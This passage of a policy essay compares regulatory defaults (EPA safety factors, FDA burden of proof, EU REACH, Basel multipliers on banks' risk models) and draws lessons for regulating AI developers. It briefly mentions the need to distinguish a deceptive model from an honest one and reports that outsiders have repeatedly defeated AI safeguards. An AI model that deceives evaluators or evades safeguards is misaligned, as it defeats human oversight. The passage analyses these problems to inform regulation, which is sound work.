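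In 2021 a federal appeals court held that EPA could not leave the limits in place without finding them safe. According to Schade's commentary on the case, the court gave the agency 60 days to either amend the limits and publish a finding of safety or revoke them. EPA revoked them that August. In November 2023 a different appeals court overturned the revocation because EPA had not properly considered keeping the uses that its own staff had thought might be safe. In December 2024 EPA proposed to end the use of chlorpyrifos on all but eleven food crops. By then the petition was 17 years old, and the old limits had been in force for most of that time. A default that binds only when the regulator makes a new decision gives little protection against a product already on the market. EU chemicals law is meant to avoid this problem by requiring data as a condition of sale.

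### Does caution distort priorities?

Nichols and Zeckhauser, two Harvard policy scholars, were writing about EPA's estimates of cancer risk, which use a different method from the reference dose. Assessors assumed that risk rises in a straight line from zero, so that even a tiny dose carries some risk. They then added several cautious assumptions about exposure. For example, they might assume that a factory always ran at full capacity, or that someone spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. Each assumption seemed prudent, but the small exaggerations multiplied together, and officials usually saw only the final figure.

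Nichols and Zeckhauser object that pessimistic estimates exaggerate some risks more than others, so officials can rank the dangers incorrectly. Exaggerating every risk by the same factor would preserve the ranking. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B then appears 2.5 times as dangerous as A, and officials restrict B, the safer chemical. If A is a substitute for B, people then use more of A and total harm rises. Assessors exaggerate the least understood risks the most, so officials tend to spend too much on them and too little on familiar ones. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it multiplied a speculative risk by 100 and a well-measured one, such as help with hacking, by 2.

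Their main real example is the 1985 decision to cut lead in petrol. EPA expected the cut to spare 150,000 children from potentially hazardous lead levels and possibly to prevent 5,000 deaths a year among middle-aged men. Critics warned that refiners would replace the lead with benzene, which causes cancer. The benzene estimate was extrapolated from workers exposed to more than a thousand times the usual concentration, whereas the estimate of adult deaths from lead covered only white men aged 40 to 59, the group with the best data. The two estimates should not have been compared directly, but the distortion did not change the decision. The benzene estimate for service stations came to fewer than four cancer cases a year, and EPA went ahead with the cut.

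Nichols and Zeckhauser would have assessors report a range, attach a probability to each estimate, and use the average. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, then

expected risk = 0.9 × 1 in 100,000 + 0.1 × 10 in 100,000 = 1.9 in 100,000

That is nearly twice the most likely figure and about a fifth of the cautious one. Officials who particularly dread cancer can give each case more weight without overstating how likely cases are. This is a better way to set priorities when the probabilities are well founded. But Nichols and Zeckhauser concede that nobody can judge the probabilities objectively for the hardest steps, such as estimating the effects of low doses from those of high ones, which are the steps for which regulators use defaults. Assessors would have to ask experts for subjective probabilities instead.

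Defaults let a regulator decide when evidence is incomplete. Clausen and Cantwell conclude that safety factors owe much of their use to their simplicity and to the fact that people often can't, or won't, put off a judgement. Some practitioners also deny that official estimates are inflated. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency disputed the view in Congress that risk experts are overcautious. The reference dose is less open to the charge of hidden caution than the cancer estimates were, because the assessment lists each factor, and a reader who thinks a combined factor of 300 is excessive can see what it consists of. The reader still can't tell how far the dose is from the most likely value, so publishing a best estimate beside it would help.

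The other defence is that a default rewards companies for producing data, since filling a gap can earn them a higher limit. The pyrethroid makers responded to that incentive, but the makers of the fungicide thiophanate-methyl apparently did not. EPA applied a factor of 3 to the fungicide in 2005 because the data were incomplete, and in 2014 it still applied a 3 to long-term exposure through food because a study of effects on the developing thyroid was missing. A company can accept a threefold reduction in the limit if its sales don't depend on the higher one. The incentive also requires the regulator to say which study would earn the higher limit. EPA can name standard tests on pregnant animals and their young, but the tests an AI regulator names may become useless with the next generation of models.

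## Placing the burden of proof on the producer

When a pesticide study is missing, EPA can divide the permitted dose by a further 3 or 10 and leave the product on sale. The strongest default would instead place the burden of proof on the producer. The regulator would treat the product as unsafe and keep it off the market until the company supplied the study.

The standard of proof determines how much evidence is enough, and a legislature can change it without changing who has to supply the evidence. For example, a law could require developers to prove their models safe but accept a two-page letter as proof. American medicines law has changed both the standard and the burden of proof since the 1930s.

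### Medicines before and after 1962

Until 1938, the US government had to prove its case against a worthless medicine, and a false claim to cure a disease was illegal only if the seller intended to defraud. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* describes how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seized Banbar, a diabetes remedy made partly of milk sugar that some patients took instead of insulin. The seller produced letters from grateful customers. Officials matched a sample of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale.

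In 1938, after an untested medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress required drug makers to send the FDA safety test results before selling a new drug. A maker could start selling the drug if the agency did not respond within 60 days, or 180 if it extended the deadline.

The law also left a gap before drugs went on sale. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the company had too little clinical evidence, and foreign officials later linked the drug to severe birth defects. But FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports that the company had meanwhile distributed it to nearly 20,000 American patients without the agency's knowledge, and that FDA identified 17 US cases of birth defects. A rule requiring proof only before an AI model's release would have a similar gap, because developers use their most capable models internally first.

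In 1962 Congress required drug makers to show that their products were effective as well as safe, and replaced automatic approval with an explicit decision by FDA. Junod notes that the law's standard of proof, "substantial evidence", is a weaker phrase than others Congress could have chosen, such as "preponderance of evidence". But the evidence had to come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies, which in practice meant clinical trials with a comparison group, so testimonials were not enough. Most of the new law's strictness came from this restriction on the kind of evidence.

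### The review of older drugs

The new requirement also covered drugs that FDA had approved on safety alone since 1938, about 4,000 of which were still on the market. Panels of outside experts reviewed some 3,400 products with 16,000 approved uses. They found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. By 1984 FDA had almost finished following up these ratings, and had judged that about a third of the drugs approved on safety alone were ineffective. Junod reports that FDA removed more than 1,000 products.

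Nobody has checked AI developers' claims on anything like the scale of FDA's drug review. The review shows how unreliable producers' claims can be when nobody requires good evidence for them. Company doctors had typically given samples to local physicians and collected letters saying patients did well. However, "ineffective" meant that a drug lacked substantial evidence, so FDA may have removed some useful drugs along with the useless ones. The review also provides little evidence about how makers behave once they know a regulator will check their claims, which is the situation an AI regulator would create.

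Removing the drugs proved harder than rating them. Courts blocked the FDA's first attempts, and the agency faced a formal hearing on every product. In 1970 it issued rules that let it withdraw a drug's approval without a hearing unless the maker submitted positive results from at least two clinical studies. By the end of 1971 it had dealt with dozens of hearing requests and found none of them justified.

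However, makers could keep selling a drug while its case was open. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision from April 2022 in a case with a 1975 docket number, and a few cases that remain unresolved. As with chlorpyrifos, delay favoured the seller because the product was already on the market. The maker of a new drug can't sell it until it is approved, and so has a strong reason to supply good evidence quickly.

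### Examining the data instead of discounting the conclusion

The FDA checks a maker's reported benefit instead of reducing it by a standard percentage. *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database* describes how its reviewers often reanalyse the raw data using the statistical methods the maker set out before the trial. Turner (2005), in *Correction/Clarification about FDA Review Documents*, explains that reviewers consult the original plan to check that the maker did not choose its hypothesis after seeing the results. If they disagree with the maker about which patients to count, they may repeat the analysis with their own selection, according to *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, a passage from an FDA handbook. Inspectors also visit the trial sites, and the National Academies say these audits cover deaths and serious adverse events patient by patient.

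The painkiller celecoxib shows why placing the burden of proof on the producer can work better than a discount. A prominent article reported that celecoxib caused less major bleeding than similar drugs, based on six months of results. The trial's plan had specified one year, and *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* notes that the regulators' analysis at one year did not confirm the benefit. Cutting the six-month benefit by 20% would still have left most of an advantage that the full results did not support.

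European regulators have depended more on the drug maker's own analysis. *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level* noted in 2014 that these regulators decided on new drugs without electronic data on individual patients. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has since run a pilot in which regulators analyse such data, and the European Commission has proposed that makers routinely submit the data with their first application to sell a drug.

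An AI regulator could borrow the practice of fixing the analysis in advance. Before testing a model, the developer would file the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, and the score that would count as crossing a threshold. This would stop the developer from picking the most favorable test or redefining the threshold after seeing the result, which a multiplier can't do. The regulator would also need the full results, not just the few samples that the EU Code guarantees.

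### How strict should the standard be?

By convention, makers of new medicines must usually design a trial so that a drug with no effect would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the false-approval rate that would do the least total harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. The best rate was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which had no existing therapy, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

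An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) sets out the method. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects for nothing, and rejecting an effective one leaves them with the disease. If half of all drugs that reach the trial work, then

expected harm after the trial = N × ½ × (c₁ × false-approval rate + c₂ × false-rejection rate)

Here N is the number of patients with the disease, c₁ is the harm to each from a useless drug, and c₂ is the harm to each from missing an effective one. Montazerhodjat and Lo also counted harm during the trial, when some volunteers may be taking a useless drug and everyone else may be waiting for a good one. They estimated c₁ at 0.07 on a scale where death is 1, and based c₂ on the death and disability the disease causes. They looked for the trial size and pass mark that minimized total harm.

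| Disease | Harm per patient from missing an effective drug (c₂) | Best false-approval rate | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

Once the results are in, the regulator should approve the drug if the chance that it is useless is below c₂ ÷ (c₁ + c₂). For pancreatic cancer that is 0.71 ÷ 0.78, or about 91%, so a patient should get the drug even if it probably doesn't work. For prostate cancer the figure is about 42%. Any uniform standard will therefore be too strict for some products or too lenient for others.

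The exact rates depend on debatable assumptions. If only one candidate drug in ten worked, the best standard would be stricter for every disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo also used the same estimate of side effects for all drugs, although a toxic cancer treatment probably does more harm than the average drug. The ordering of the diseases is more reliable than the percentages. The FDA has kept the conventional approach. *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that even the agency's draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new data with earlier knowledge, lists calibration to the false-approval rate as its first method.

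The same reasoning could justify a much stricter standard for AI than for medicines. If wrongly releasing a model would do 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly holding it back, a regulator should release it only if the chance that it is dangerous is below about 1 in 1,000. Where the harms are closer in size, as they may be for a model that gives poor financial advice, such a strict standard would do more harm than it prevented. Unlike the public, the dying patient also accepts the risk personally and stands to gain from it.

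### Chemicals in the United States and Europe

US law on industrial chemicals long put the burden of proof on the regulator. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left tens of thousands of existing chemicals on the market without review. To restrict one, EPA had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and that no less burdensome measure would be adequate. To order tests, the agency generally needed evidence that the chemical might be dangerous, and this was often the evidence that the tests would have provided. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of EPA's ban on asbestos, largely because the agency had not justified rejecting milder measures.

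New chemicals followed the same pattern as new drugs under the 1938 law. A company notified EPA 90 days before starting production and could go ahead if the agency did not act. Since Congress reformed the chemicals law in 2016, EPA must make an explicit finding on each new chemical before a company can produce it. EPA can also order tests more easily and no longer has to choose the least burdensome measure. For chemicals already in use, however, the agency still has to establish the risk.

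The European Union reversed the burden of proof with its REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007. Under the principle of "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical per year must register it with safety data, and larger quantities require more data. Companies also had to register chemicals that were already on sale, in stages ending in 2018.

Many companies filed poor data. The European Chemicals Agency has found required safety information missing from most of the files it has examined closely, although it tends to select those that look deficient. The agency doesn't judge the quality of a file before the company starts selling. It initially had to examine only 5% of files in depth, and the EU raised the share to 20% in 2020. A company could therefore formally meet its burden of proof with a deficient file and keep selling while the agency worked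 through its sample. FDA's rule works better because regulators review the evidence before the product reaches the market.

### Proposals for AI

Several proposals would apply this model to AI. *Taking control* (2023) would prohibit development above a set amount of computing power unless the developer provided affirmative evidence of safety. In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues propose that the regulator name the risks and set a limit for each, and that the developer show that its activities stay below those limits. Their illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Because the regulator would set the limits, developers could not loosen them.

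The limits would need more careful definition, because Wasil and colleagues do not specify whether 1 in 100,000 applies to each model, each year or each company. Their comparison with nuclear power shows how easily such numbers can be misstated. *Taking control* describes the US rule as requiring less than a 0.1% chance that a reactor increases cancer risks for people living nearby. Wasil and colleagues explain that, for deaths from reactor accidents, the 0.1% is a share of other risks people already face, not the probability of a fatal accident.

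Evidence for such small probabilities is also hard to get. To show at 95% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases, a developer would need to run about 300,000 independent tests, all representative of real use, without a failure. Wasil and colleagues therefore want evidence from the model's internal workings and training as well as its behaviour. A developer might have to show, for example, that its tools can distinguish a deceptive model from an honest one when both give identical answers. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

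Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, rely less on exact probabilities. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they propose a limit under which a model must not be substantially more useful to an attacker than existing sources such as scientific papers. They recommend setting limits conservatively, and suggest about halfway to human expert level for models that anyone can download. Developers could also have to show that the upper end of the confidence interval, not just the average, is below the limit.

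Suppose a regulator allows a model to improve novices' success at a dangerous task by at most 10 percentage points. A study finds an improvement of 6 points, give or take 5. The true figure could be as high as 11, so the model fails. With four times as many participants, the same average would have a margin of about 2.5 points, and the model would pass at 8.5. The developer therefore has a reason to run the larger study, much as a chemical company does when the regulator uses the lower end of the confidence interval for a benchmark dose.

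### Can anyone prove a general-purpose model safe?

A drug maker has to prove its case for the uses on the label, but a general-purpose model has no comparable list. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, partly because what a model can do depends on the tools and other systems people connect to it. Raman and colleagues concede that proof may not be straightforward for such models, but argue that requiring it would encourage developers to release models in phases. A limited release could supply evidence about ordinary misuse and failing safeguards, though it would help less with a catastrophe that a single early user could cause.

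If a developer fails to meet the burden of proof, a regulator can also impose a consequence milder than a ban. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI activated stronger safeguards for GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the models needed them. Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that further testing would show a dangerous level of ability. Both companies in effect required proof that a model lacked a dangerous ability, and added safeguards when they didn't have that proof. A regulator could make this compulsory without requiring developers to prove a model safe for every use. It would then have to decide how much proof to require that the safeguards work, given that outsiders have repeatedly defeated them.

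Some advocates accept that the strict version may stop development. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single project to build highly capable AI, recommends strict adherence to affirmative safety but admits that developers may not be able to produce watertight cases before training very advanced models. It quotes an early Anthropic policy in which the company wrote that affirmative evidence of safety was "generally not possible today" and that this implied a commitment to pause if necessary. Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise to pause unilaterally. A standard that nobody can meet works as a ban, so legislators should decide whether they want a ban before they adopt such a standard as a rule of evidence.

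### Safety cases and false assurance

Developers would probably present their proof as a safety case. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues adapted the method from six UK industries to catastrophic risks from AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision the company has already made. They quote a published AI example that included evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected that safety cases distort judgement and argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

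Feakins and colleagues think the method is sound but that AI researchers apply it too late. Much of the AI literature argues that a finished model is safe to release because the developer's tests found nothing wrong. They reply that an aircraft is safe because engineers reduced the dangers throughout its design, and that testing is only one step. A proper safety case would begin before training, record decisions such as how to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, and continue until the developer retires the model.

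That would make a safety case more informative, but the developer would still write it. *Safety Cases* proposed also preparing a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But they also say that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, so the rejection doesn't show whether one would be useful as a rebuttal to a safety case. An AI regulator could commission the risk case from outside reviewers and give them the developer's raw results, which would be closer to what the FDA's reviewers do.

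### The cost of delay

A burden of proof also delays products that turn out to be safe. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece, argues that the FDA has an incentive to be too slow, because newspapers write about the victims of a bad drug while nobody can identify the people who died waiting for a good one. AI could involve the same imbalance, for instance if a regulator held back a model that would have helped doctors or found security flaws before attackers did. Isakov and colleagues' method partly answers this objection because it counts the harm from waiting, and for pancreatic cancer it recommends a far lower standard than usual. Applying it to AI would require estimating the harm from a month's delay, which would vary greatly between models.

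A regulator can also shorten the delay without lowering the standard. Americans argued for two decades about whether the 1962 law made new medicines reach them later than people in other countries. According to FDA, the argument faded after 1992, when drug companies began paying fees to fund reviews and the agency committed to performance goals. A review now takes FDA six to ten months, which is still long for AI, where a developer may release several models in a year. Fees could pay for more reviewers in AI as well, but the regulator would then depend on money from the companies it judges. METR avoided this dependence by taking no payment for its work at Anthropic.

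## Multipliers on banks' own risk models

Since the late 1990s, banking supervisors have let large banks calculate their own trading risk and have multiplied the result by at least 3. Trading positions change every day, so supervisors can't make banks wait for a review, as the FDA does with drug makers. The multiplier rises if a bank's losses exceed its predictions too often, so two banks that report the same risk can face different capital requirements.

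### Why banks use their own models

A bank has to fund part of its business with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, so that it can absorb losses and still repay its depositors. Capital costs a bank more than deposits do, so banks generally want to hold less of it than supervisors would like. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the main industrial countries, agreed on a common minimum that mainly covered the risk of borrowers failing to repay. It did not explicitly cover market risk, the risk that prices move against a bank's trading positions.

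In 1993 the Basle Committee proposed a standard formula for market risk. Banks asked to use the models they had already built to manage their trading, and the committee agreed in principle in 1995. The committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) gives the final terms. A bank's own model can allow for positions that tend to offset one another, which a simple formula mostly can't. Using the actual portfolios of several major banks, the committee (1996) estimated that banks' own models would generally produce a lower capital requirement than the standard method. It considered this a proper reward for spreading risks and building good models.

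The arrangement also rewarded banks for underreporting their risk. With a multiplier of 3, each dollar a bank took off its reported figure reduced its requirement by about three dollars.

### Three times value at risk

The reported figure is value at risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. If a bank's value at risk is $10 million, it should lose more than that on two or three days a year. For capital purposes the bank calculates the figure over ten days, often by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of 10, or about 3.2. It must use at least a year of past prices. Then

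capital requirement = the higher of yesterday's value at risk and M × average value at risk over the past 60 trading days

where the multiplier M is at least 3.

Many banks objected that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The Basle Committee replied that value at risk describes an ordinary bad day, whereas capital has to last through a long run of losses. It also noted that extreme price movements are more common than the usual statistical assumptions imply, that past prices can be a poor guide to future ones, and that most models ignored trading within the day. The committee judged a multiplier of 3 reasonable given all this, but did not derive the number from these weaknesses. The multiplier is mostly a safety margin, since it would apply even to a bank whose value at risk was exactly right.

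### A multiplier that follows the bank's record

The rest of the multiplier depends on backtesting, the comparison of past predictions with outcomes. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996) tells supervisors to do this every quarter. They count the "exceptions" over the past twelve months (about 250 trading days), which are the days on which the bank lost more than its one-day value at risk. An accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions a year.

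| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model has at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | no penalty |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4.1% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% |

Suppose two banks both report an average ten-day value at risk of $100 million. Bank A had three exceptions in the past year and needs $300 million of capital for its trading. Bank B had eight and needs $375 million. If Bank B improves its model and has four or fewer exceptions over the following twelve months, its requirement falls to $300 million.

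The increases correct for bias and, unlike the 3, are derived mathematically. A bank with five exceptions in 250 days has covered 98% of days instead of 99%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the loss a bank exceeds on 1% of days is about 1.14 times the loss it exceeds on 2% of days. Multiplying 3 by 1.14 gives roughly 3.4. The same calculation gives the other multipliers in the table to within a few hundredths. The committee admitted that real trading results have more extreme losses than a normal distribution, so the proper correction may be larger.

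A bank with an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of landing in the yellow or red zone in any one year by bad luck alone. Over ten separate years, the chance of this happening at least once is about 68%. Raising the threshold would spare more of these banks but let more bad models through, and the existing threshold already misses many. If a bank's value at risk is 12% too low, losses will exceed that figure about twice as often as they should, yet the bank still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone for the year. If the figure is 19% too low, the chance falls to 13%. These percentages again assume normally distributed results.

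The committee therefore did not make the yellow-zone increases automatic. The bank bears the burden of proof and can avoid an increase by showing that its model is sound. It should document each exception and its cause. The increase should apply if the bank's computers recorded an overseas office's positions incorrectly, but the supervisor may decide against it if markets suddenly became far more volatile and nearly every bank's model failed. In the red zone, the supervisor should raise the multiplier to 4 in all but the most extraordinary circumstances, and can withdraw permission to use the model if it has severe faults.

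The highest multiplier is only a third above the lowest, so it can't fully correct for a bank that greatly understates its risk. A bank that reported half its true risk would hold only two-thirds of the intended capital, even at the highest multiplier of 4. For errors of that size, the supervisor has to use its power to withdraw the model.

The committee later applied the same scale to banks whose models could not properly estimate the risk that a particular company would default or suffer some other shock. *Modifications to the Market Risk Amendment*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, which houses the committee, required such a bank to use the equivalent of a multiplier of 4 for this risk until it could show that its methods were adequate. It could then use 3. This is a rebuttable default, much like EPA's factor for missing data, and a supervisor can apply it before the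 bank has any track record.

### How the multiplier changed

Value at risk shows where the worst 1% of losses begin, but not how large those losses are. After the 2008 financial crisis, the committee made banks add a second value at risk, calculated from a period of severe market stress and also multiplied by at least 3. In rules published in 2016 and revised in 2019, it replaced both with expected shortfall, the average of the worst 2.5% of losses, again based on a period of stress. Expected shortfall is multiplied by at least 1.5, rising to 2 for a bank with ten or more exceptions.

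The new measure already allows for some of what the 3 was meant to cover, such as extreme losses and a calm recent past, so the lower multiplier doesn't mean that the committee had come to trust banks more. Eight exceptions still raise the requirement by 25%, and ten still raise it by a third. The committee also began testing individual trading desks, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year loses the right to use its model. By late 2026, the EU, the UK and the US had all postponed or not yet finalised this part of the rules, so their large banks were still using the multiplier of 3.

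### The output floor

A multiplier can't stop a bank from building a model that makes almost everything look safe. The committee's final post-crisis reforms, agreed in 2017, therefore include an output floor. A bank adds up its risk-weighted assets twice, once using its own models where it has permission and once using only the committee's standard formulas. The total it uses for its capital requirement can't be lower than 72.5% of the standard total.

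Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets come to €100 billion by the standard formulas and €60 billion by its own models. The floor raises the €60 billion to €72.5 billion. At a basic requirement of 8%, the bank needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion. If its models had given €80 billion, the floor would have had no effect.

The committee had already used a floor in 1996, when it barred banks' own estimates of the risk in individual shares and bonds from falling below half of the standard charge. A floor needs no backtesting, so it works even where losses are too rare to test a model. But a bank with excellent models and unusually safe loans gets the same 72.5% floor as a bank that has deliberately underestimated its risks. Once a bank is at the floor, replacing a risky loan with a safer one also doesn't lower its capital requirement if the standard formulas treat the two alike.

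The EU has been phasing in the floor since January 2025. It is 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030, with some temporary concessions after that, including for loans to companies without a credit rating. The UK's version was due to start on 1 January 2027 and reach 72.5% in 2030.

The US had no 72.5% floor in force in late 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), the Federal Reserve was still preparing its final rules on 1 December. *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, reported that the Fed aimed to finish by the end of the year, and that the March proposal would cut banks' capital requirements by about 5%, whereas an earlier version might have raised them by 20%. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, pointed out that the proposal set no deadline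 for banks to comply. For loans, however, the largest American banks already face a stricter floor than European ones, because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bars them from using their own models to go below the standard requirement.

### Banks that overstated their risk

The first studies of real trading records found that banks were too cautious. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) used confidential daily figures from six large US banks, mostly for January 1998 to March 2000. The banks had 16 exceptions over a combined 3,640 trading days, whereas accurate models would have produced about 36. At four of the six banks, the average value at risk was between 1.6 and more than 3 times the loss that the bank actually exceeded on 1% of days.

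Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found an even larger gap at the six biggest Canadian banks. They expected 74 exceptions in 7,354 trading days and found two. Their measure of overstatement ranged from 19% to 79% across the banks.

These banks were holding more capital than the rules intended, so they had no obvious motive to deceive. Some of the overstatement came from how banks added up their risks. Many calculated value at risk separately for, say, currencies and interest rates and then summed the results, as if every market would have its worst day at once. Supervisors required banks that calculated risks separately to add them this way. Berkowitz and O’Brien also noted that the test penalises banks only for too many exceptions, which gives them some reason to be cautious. Manganelli (2001), of the European Central Bank, made the same point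 in *Comments on “How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?”*. The three most cautious banks in the American study had less experience of modelling and generally simpler models, which fits the idea that banks add a margin when they don't trust their figures.

Banks' risk models looked somewhat more cautious than they were, because the banks' daily profits included customer fees and their value at risk did not. Fees arrive whether markets rise or fall, so they could cover a trading loss that would otherwise have counted as an exception. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average daily profit from its results, the overall rate of exceptions rose to about 1%, the correct level, although the rates at the three most cautious banks hardly changed. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson, in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, found that most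 banks validated their models on profits that included fees and trading within the day. In 1996 the Basle Committee had urged banks to run a second test on the profit or loss they would have made if they had held their positions unchanged overnight. Regulators that base a correction on a firm's record therefore have to control how the firm keeps that record.

The count of exceptions also didn't measure the size of the losses. Of the 16 exceptions in the American study, 14 fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large hedge fund nearly collapsed. One bank's worst daily loss in those months was about ten times its average one-day value at risk for the period. The rule required capital of three times the ten-day value at risk, or roughly 9.5 times the one-day figure, so that single loss would have used up about all the capital required for the bank's trading.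 A multiplier of 3 was therefore not too large for this bank. Yet the backtest would not have raised it, because the bank had only three exceptions in more than two years and would have stayed in the green zone throughout.

### Banks that understated their risk

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found that large banks' VaR figures were highly conservative before the financial crisis, but that during it losses exceeded those figures too often and in clusters. A model based on calm years would fail this way even if the bank was honest. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, investigated whether motive also played a part.

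Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly reports by 16 American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to the expected 0.63. But the average was 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 afterwards. They then compared each bank's capital at the start of a quarter with its exceptions during that quarter, allowing for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all banks at once. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions. Under some simplifying assumptions, this corresponds to reporting a value at risk about 20% too low.

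Taking more risk would not by itself explain the result, because a bank that makes bigger bets should report a bigger value at risk, and its losses should still exceed that figure on 1 day in 100. The pattern was also stronger when a bank had more to gain from understating its risk, such as when trading made up more of its business or when its share price had just fallen, which makes new capital harder to raise. In the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, a fall in capital of the same size went with more than four extra exceptions.

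Some of this could happen at an honest bank whose model failed badly in the crisis, since that failure might have led to losses, a shortage of capital and then more exceptions. To separate motive from incompetence, Begley and colleagues looked at the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with few exceptions has good reason to stay below five and avoid extra scrutiny, but one that expects to reach five anyway has less to lose by understating its risk. Banks with up to three exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 0.28 in the next quarter, while banks with four to eight averaged 2.38.

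The paper argues that the quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change abruptly at that boundary. But only 24 observations were in the higher group, against 392 in the lower. Exceptions also tend to cluster, so a bank with several recent ones would probably have more whatever its motives. The link with capital is more convincing evidence because, even if bad models explain part of it, the reported figures were least reliable when a bank was weakest.

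### Loans rated by banks' own models

From 2007 the Basel II rules let banks use their own models for loans as well. The bank estimated each borrower's probability of default within a year, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement. Supervisors had to approve each model, and banks had to show that they had used it internally for at least three years.

Approval took time, which created a natural experiment in Germany. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used the central bank's register of large loans to study 45 banks that had adopted the new approach. During the changeover, each bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its estimates of default probability and others still under the standard method, but it made estimates for both. One company might therefore borrow from two banks, only one of which could save capital by rating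 it as safer.

For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. This lowered the capital requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%, because the requirement is not proportional to the estimate. The approved models also underestimated actual default rates, and using the actual rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Basel II included a flat multiplier for loans under banks' own models, but it was 1.06, which the committee had chosen to keep overall capital roughly steady.

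The banks charged higher interest on the loans they rated as safer, so they probably had a fair idea of the true risk. Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud, and they found no sign that banks lowered their risk estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new approach. The underestimates were worst for new loans, for banks short of capital, and where the rules let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. This looks like the result of many defensible choices that happened to favour the banks, and supervisors who examine a model before approving it may find nothing wrong with any single choice.

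Plosser and Santos (2018) found similar evidence in the United States. Their paper, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, examined syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to one borrower, and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk than others in the same syndicate. In a later review of the research, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) concluded that regulators should rely more on simple measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets, regardless of their risk. The leverage ratio removes the incentive to understate risk, but it also requires a bank to hold as much capital against a safe government bond as against a speculative loan of the same size.

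### Why the multiplier needs frequent outcomes

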